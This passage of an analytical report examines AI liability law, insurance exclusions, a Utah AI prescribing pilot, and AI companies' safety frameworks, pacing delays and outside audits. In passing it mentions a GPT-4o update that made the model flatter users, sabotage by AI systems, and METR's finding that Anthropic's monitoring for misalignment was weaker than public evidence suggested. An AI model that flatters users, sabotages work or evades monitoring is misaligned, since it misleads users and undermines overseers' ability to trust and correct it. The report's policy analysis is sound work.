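| EU Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | Yes, if they cause the listed kinds of damage | Only through compensation afterwards |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, in those uses | Not its purpose |
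| EU AI Act, most powerful models | August 2025 | Mostly no | Yes |
| California frontier law | January 2026 | No | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | No | Yes |

An AI overview about head injuries that leaves out a warning sign could harm more than 50 people in a year, but it would not count as a catastrophe under either state's law because the people would be harmed one at a time.

### A written threshold in Utah

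A Utah pilot comes closer than any of these laws to specifying when an AI system is good enough for a particular job. The pilot began in October 2026 and lets an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments from a short list of creams and gels, without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026).

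If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. Finding no errors among 100 patients therefore makes an error rate above about 3% unlikely. With 500 patients, that threshold falls to 0.6%. The weekly sample provides weaker evidence. If it contained 20 patients and 1% of prescriptions were wrong, it would include an error in only about 18% of weeks.

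The stages are based on patient counts, and a complete threshold would also state how many wrong prescriptions stop the pilot. But the order is sensible, because the physician can catch errors before they reach patients while the error rate is least certain, and the short list of treatments limits the harm from errors that reach patients later. A general chatbot gets no such trial for any one kind of question, although it may answer questions about far more dangerous drugs.

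### Insurance

Insurers could charge companies premiums now to cover uncertain future judgments over AI errors, but some are reluctant to do so. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from certain policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

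An insurance exclusion leaves the company to pay the whole of a court award itself. That matters much more to a small business with a chatbot on its website than to Google, so exclusions may discourage AI companies' customers more than the AI companies themselves. Insurers at Lloyd's of London, however, have offered cover for chatbot errors through a start-up called Armilla. Its policies can pay out if a system becomes much less accurate than when Armilla assessed it, which requires someone to measure an error rate and put it in a contract.

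### Whether any launch has changed

Privacy regulation has delayed at least one chatbot. In June 2023 Google postponed Bard's EU launch after Ireland's data protection regulator complained that it had received too little information. Google released Bard there a month later. Character.AI's ban on minors may be the best example of lawsuits leading a company to restrict its product.

There is little sign that liability for wrong answers has stopped a release. Google changed the disputed overview and announced an appeal. OpenAI began rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous agents, on 1 October 2026, while the San Francisco cases were still unresolved. A company might still have tightened its tests or dropped a feature on its lawyers' advice without announcing it.

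Courts also move more slowly than AI companies. Moffatt waited 15 months for C$812, and Walters's suit took about two years, by which time OpenAI had replaced the model that generated the accusation against him. A manager deciding on a launch this month may reasonably expect any judgment to come after the product has been replaced and one company has won the market. One large verdict could quickly change that calculation by giving every company a figure for L. The plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI rushed its testing could also bring its launch records into evidence at a trial. Those records would show what error rate its managers knew about when they decided to release.

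## What companies have promised in place of caution

While courts work out what companies owe for AI errors, the companies decide for themselves when a model is fit for release, and several have published safety frameworks explaining how. Google had only broad principles when it kept LaMDA from the public, and it abandoned that caution within four months of ChatGPT's launch. A written framework may last longer, but only if outsiders can verify that the company follows it, the company faces consequences for breaking it, and it still applies after a rival has launched first.

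### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI follows four steps:

1. It chooses which dangers to track. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the abilities involved. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself meet these conditions.
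2. It sets two levels for each danger. A model is "High" in biology if it gives someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat. It is "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.
3. It tests the model. Automated tests come first, each with a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a level. Experts may then investigate further. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, since attackers might get around refusals, and treats the result as a minimum.
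4. It adds safeguards. A High model needs them before release. A Critical model needs them during development, and OpenAI's rule is to halt development until it has specified what would be sufficient.

An internal group of leaders recommends whether to release the model. Top management can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI slowed Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model's hacking abilities had reached the Critical level, then released it in September. The release may have complied with the framework, because failing to rule out a level is different from finding that a model has reached it, and OpenAI may have specified sufficient safeguards in the meantime. However, OpenAI's own managers judged whether the release complied.

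Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers similar dangers, plus sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily. Earlier versions listed the controls that future models would need. Anthropic decided these lists were too rigid and now favours asking developers for a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely. It concedes that companies may disagree about what counts as a good argument, which makes the standard harder for outsiders to check.

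### Ordinary mistakes

Neither framework limits how often a chatbot may be wrong. A model with little knowledge of biology will easily pass OpenAI's biology safety tests, so this kind of rule can make a less accurate model easier to release.

Even a large total of ordinary harm may not meet OpenAI's criteria. If a chatbot gave 50 billion answers a year and one in 10 million seriously injured someone, it would cause 5,000 injuries, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the danger would probably not meet the condition that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, because OpenAI could notice and correct the fault partway through the year.

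Both companies say they deal with lesser harms outside these frameworks. OpenAI's most relevant promise about false statements came after a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. It promised to let hallucination block a launch but gave no number. The frameworks therefore do little to replace the caution that ChatGPT's success weakened. Google had worried about false, biased and offensive replies from LaMDA, and hardly any of those would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

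### OpenAI's clause about rivals

If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

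The company argues that another developer's reckless release limits what its own safeguards can achieve. If one company's chatbot will help an amateur make a weapon, another company's refusal protects fewer people. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and cited Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to humanity's survival.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks if several companies apply it separately. Suppose a careless company's model creates a 5% chance of disaster in a year, and five careful companies each add an independent 0.1%. The total is

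1 − 0.95 × 0.999⁵ ≈ 5.5%

If one careful company relaxes until its risk is 1%, the total rises to 6.3%, which the company might call a small change. If all five careful companies do the same, the total is 9.7%. These figures are invented, and the real increase would be smaller if attackers used the least protected model. But each company could follow its rule while the industry became much more dangerous.

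OpenAI's promise to announce any change is the most useful condition, because outsiders would at least know about the change. Its promise to stay more protective than the rival guarantees less, because OpenAI did not say how much more protective it would be.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic had a stricter policy until 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy specified which safeguards would keep risk acceptable at each level of capability, and that Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it could not provide them. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

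For models that could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends protections that even such a team would be unlikely to defeat. Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, apply them to more uses, and advise governments on how to detect the threat.

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The company does still make some promises that depend on its competitors:

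| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| All close competitors have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
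| A close race with at least one careless competitor | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The first two promises apply only to models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. The last row describes the situation most like Google's in early 2023. A promise would be most useful in that situation, but Anthropic offers only an intention.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, objects that the company abandoned many commitments, including a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the revision and joined Anthropic after it had made those commitments, thinks it was a mistake to make them so specific. Anthropic's argument is reasonable if its own pause would not slow anyone else, but every other leading company can make the same argument. Anthropic also gave up the promise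 in case a competitor behaved badly later, while admitting that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

Anthropic has since revised the policy four more times, most recently in July 2026. It has twice changed its definition of AI that automates research, which it says "has proven difficult to operationalize". Frequent revision makes sense in a field that changes this fast, but it also lets a company avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. Anthropic does, however, need its board's approval for each change and must publish it by the date it takes effect.

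Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks companies can enforce good practice on one another without binding promises. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI provided some independent support for this when it acknowledged in its framework that its reports on models' capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. But exceptions can spread too. OpenAI published its clause about competitors in 2025, and Anthropic made its own promises depend on competitors ten months later, though it may have reached the idea independently.

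### Shorter safety tests

A company can also keep its safety rules and spend less time applying them. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from several months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. It published its new framework soon afterwards, and The Decoder linked the framework to the reports of shortened testing.

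OpenAI gave a similar reason in the framework itself, saying it needed tests that could keep up with more frequent releases of better models. That reason is fair for questions a computer can mark, but OpenAI also describes its automated tests as measuring "proxies" for dangerous abilities, with slower work by experts to validate them.

Time matters most for faults that nobody has thought to test for. Suppose a team of testers would find a particular fault after 30 days on average, with the same chance of finding it each day. The chance of finding it within t days is

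1 − e^(−t/30)

which is 21% for a week and 99.8% for six months. A team four times as large could do nearly as well in a quarter of the time, so a shorter test isn't always a weaker one. To judge, outsiders would need to know how many people took part and what they tried. OpenAI set no minimum testing time in its rules for evaluations, so cutting months to days did not break them.

### Models held back in 2026

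Some companies have recently given up more than their frameworks clearly required. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. This resembles the staged release that Landolt and colleagues modelled. Unlike Google with LaMDA, Anthropic held back because it was worried about what the model did well.

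On 30 November Amodei announced further steps. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

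In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and in November it voluntarily delayed its training. A company can evidently slow down without a binding promise, but outsiders could not have predicted the delay from the policy and cannot count on another.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The effect on danger may be much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress:

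| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after every model | About 2 weeks until AI automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait after every model | About 2 months, and 3.5–5 months |

The training delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. When training starts in January, the company can use whatever it has learned in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the resulting delay, and such forecasts are very uncertain. Even if the resulting delay were five times as long as estimated, it would be about two weeks.

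Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, and hopes that slowing down could gain a year or two in total. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model and found that waits alone would gain much less time than that. In the model, a 14-day wait postponed superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI system during each wait, and it is only slightly worse than the new one.

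The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's earlier proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After seeing the 14-day figure, he changed the lower speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Lifland is more positive about waiting periods, partly because companies would gain practice at slowing down, but he wants a pause in AI research while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

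It is hard to tell how much these measures hurt Anthropic. A commenter on the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) noted that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Yet investors did not seem alarmed. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. The shares had been on the market for less than two weeks and may have risen for other reasons, but a company has less to fear from waiting if investors do not react badly when it slows down.

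Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for everyone to slow down. A leading company can benefit from a shared limit on the pace of development because it keeps competitors behind. Others therefore have reason to examine the proposal closely, but a limit that benefits Anthropic can also make the public safer.

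### A shared limit on perplexity

Competitors would be less likely to exploit one company's restraint if they all accepted the same limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each one.

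OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of n places, then

loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right word (in practice, a piece of a word) a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity trend, though it gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for accepting that disadvantage and called perplexity a good candidate for tracking progress.

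Four days later, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave the equivalent figures for Anthropic. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's concern that a limit would encourage companies to get more out of that stage, and that they could use the time to find better ways to train models. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, largely because of reinforcement learning.

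Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that companies could game a perplexity limit, since a model could be very capable without using the letter Z. A company could train its model to treat certain text as nearly impossible. If the model gives one word in every 1,000 a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, its loss rises by about 0.23 and its perplexity goes from 8 to about 10, although it is as capable as before at almost everything. An auditor who tested the model directly might catch a trick this crude, but would probably miss some subtler ones.

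Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be useful alongside other measures. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) dismissed OpenAI's proposal as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". His criticism is fair until the companies agree on a number and on what happens to anyone who exceeds it. Even then, the limit would apply to how capable a model is, and a chatbot well below it could still give wrong medical advice.

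### What outside reviewers can find

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of its risk report only when the report covers a model that could automate AI research and leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. A trust that helps govern the company can also request one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their criticism.

An October 2026 review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows what such access can achieve. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

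METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves credit for showing those examples to a critic. But anyone relying on the public report alone would have overestimated Anthropic's monitoring, and other companies' public reports could mislead in the same way.

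METR's main reason for agreeing will also weaken over time. If risk is low because models cannot do much damage, each more capable model needs a new argument that its risk is low.

More companies should soon face outside scrutiny. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026. Reuters reported that deadline in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and also that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for a common standard to audit against. The companies will also choose their own auditors, who may hesitate to criticise a client as bluntly as METR criticised Anthropic.

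### When the next rival launches

The companies' promises differ in how well they would hold up against a competitor's successful launch:

| Promise | Who can check it | Cost of breaking it | After a rival's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Mostly OpenAI, with outside testers at its discretion | Criticism, and perhaps lost staff | OpenAI may reduce safeguards if its conditions are met |
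| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic's staff and some outside reviewers | Criticism, and perhaps lost staff | The promise to delay ends if Anthropic loses its lead |
| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic's staff and any evaluators it admits | Embarrassment | Anthropic can end it at any time |
| Perplexity limits | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | They hold only if the rival accepts them too |
| White House Accord | Auditors whom the companies hire | The administration's displeasure | It covers six American companies |

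Companies are unlikely to be fined for breaking their voluntary frameworks. California can penalise a large developer for violating the framework it publishes under state law, but OpenAI and Anthropic both use separate documents to meet their legal duties. Promises that go further than the law, including most of those about pausing, are in the voluntary documents.

If a company breaks a promise, its employees can hurt it by leaving or speaking out, and many employees want stronger rules. In July 2026, 1,386 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. It said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Altman said that companies might have to pace development to give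 society time to prepare (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just occasional decisions to slow down. The Accord's auditors could help with verification, but they have no power over companies that didn't sign it. No Chinese developer signed it, and Amodei estimates that the best Chinese models are, in most cases, no more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones.

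Anthropic's delay may provide an early test of whether a company will stay cautious when a competitor moves ahead. It will not start training its next model until January, and it has put general releases on hold until its filters improve. If a competitor launches a much better product in the meantime and Anthropic still waits, it will have withstood the kind of pressure that led Google to give up its restraint.
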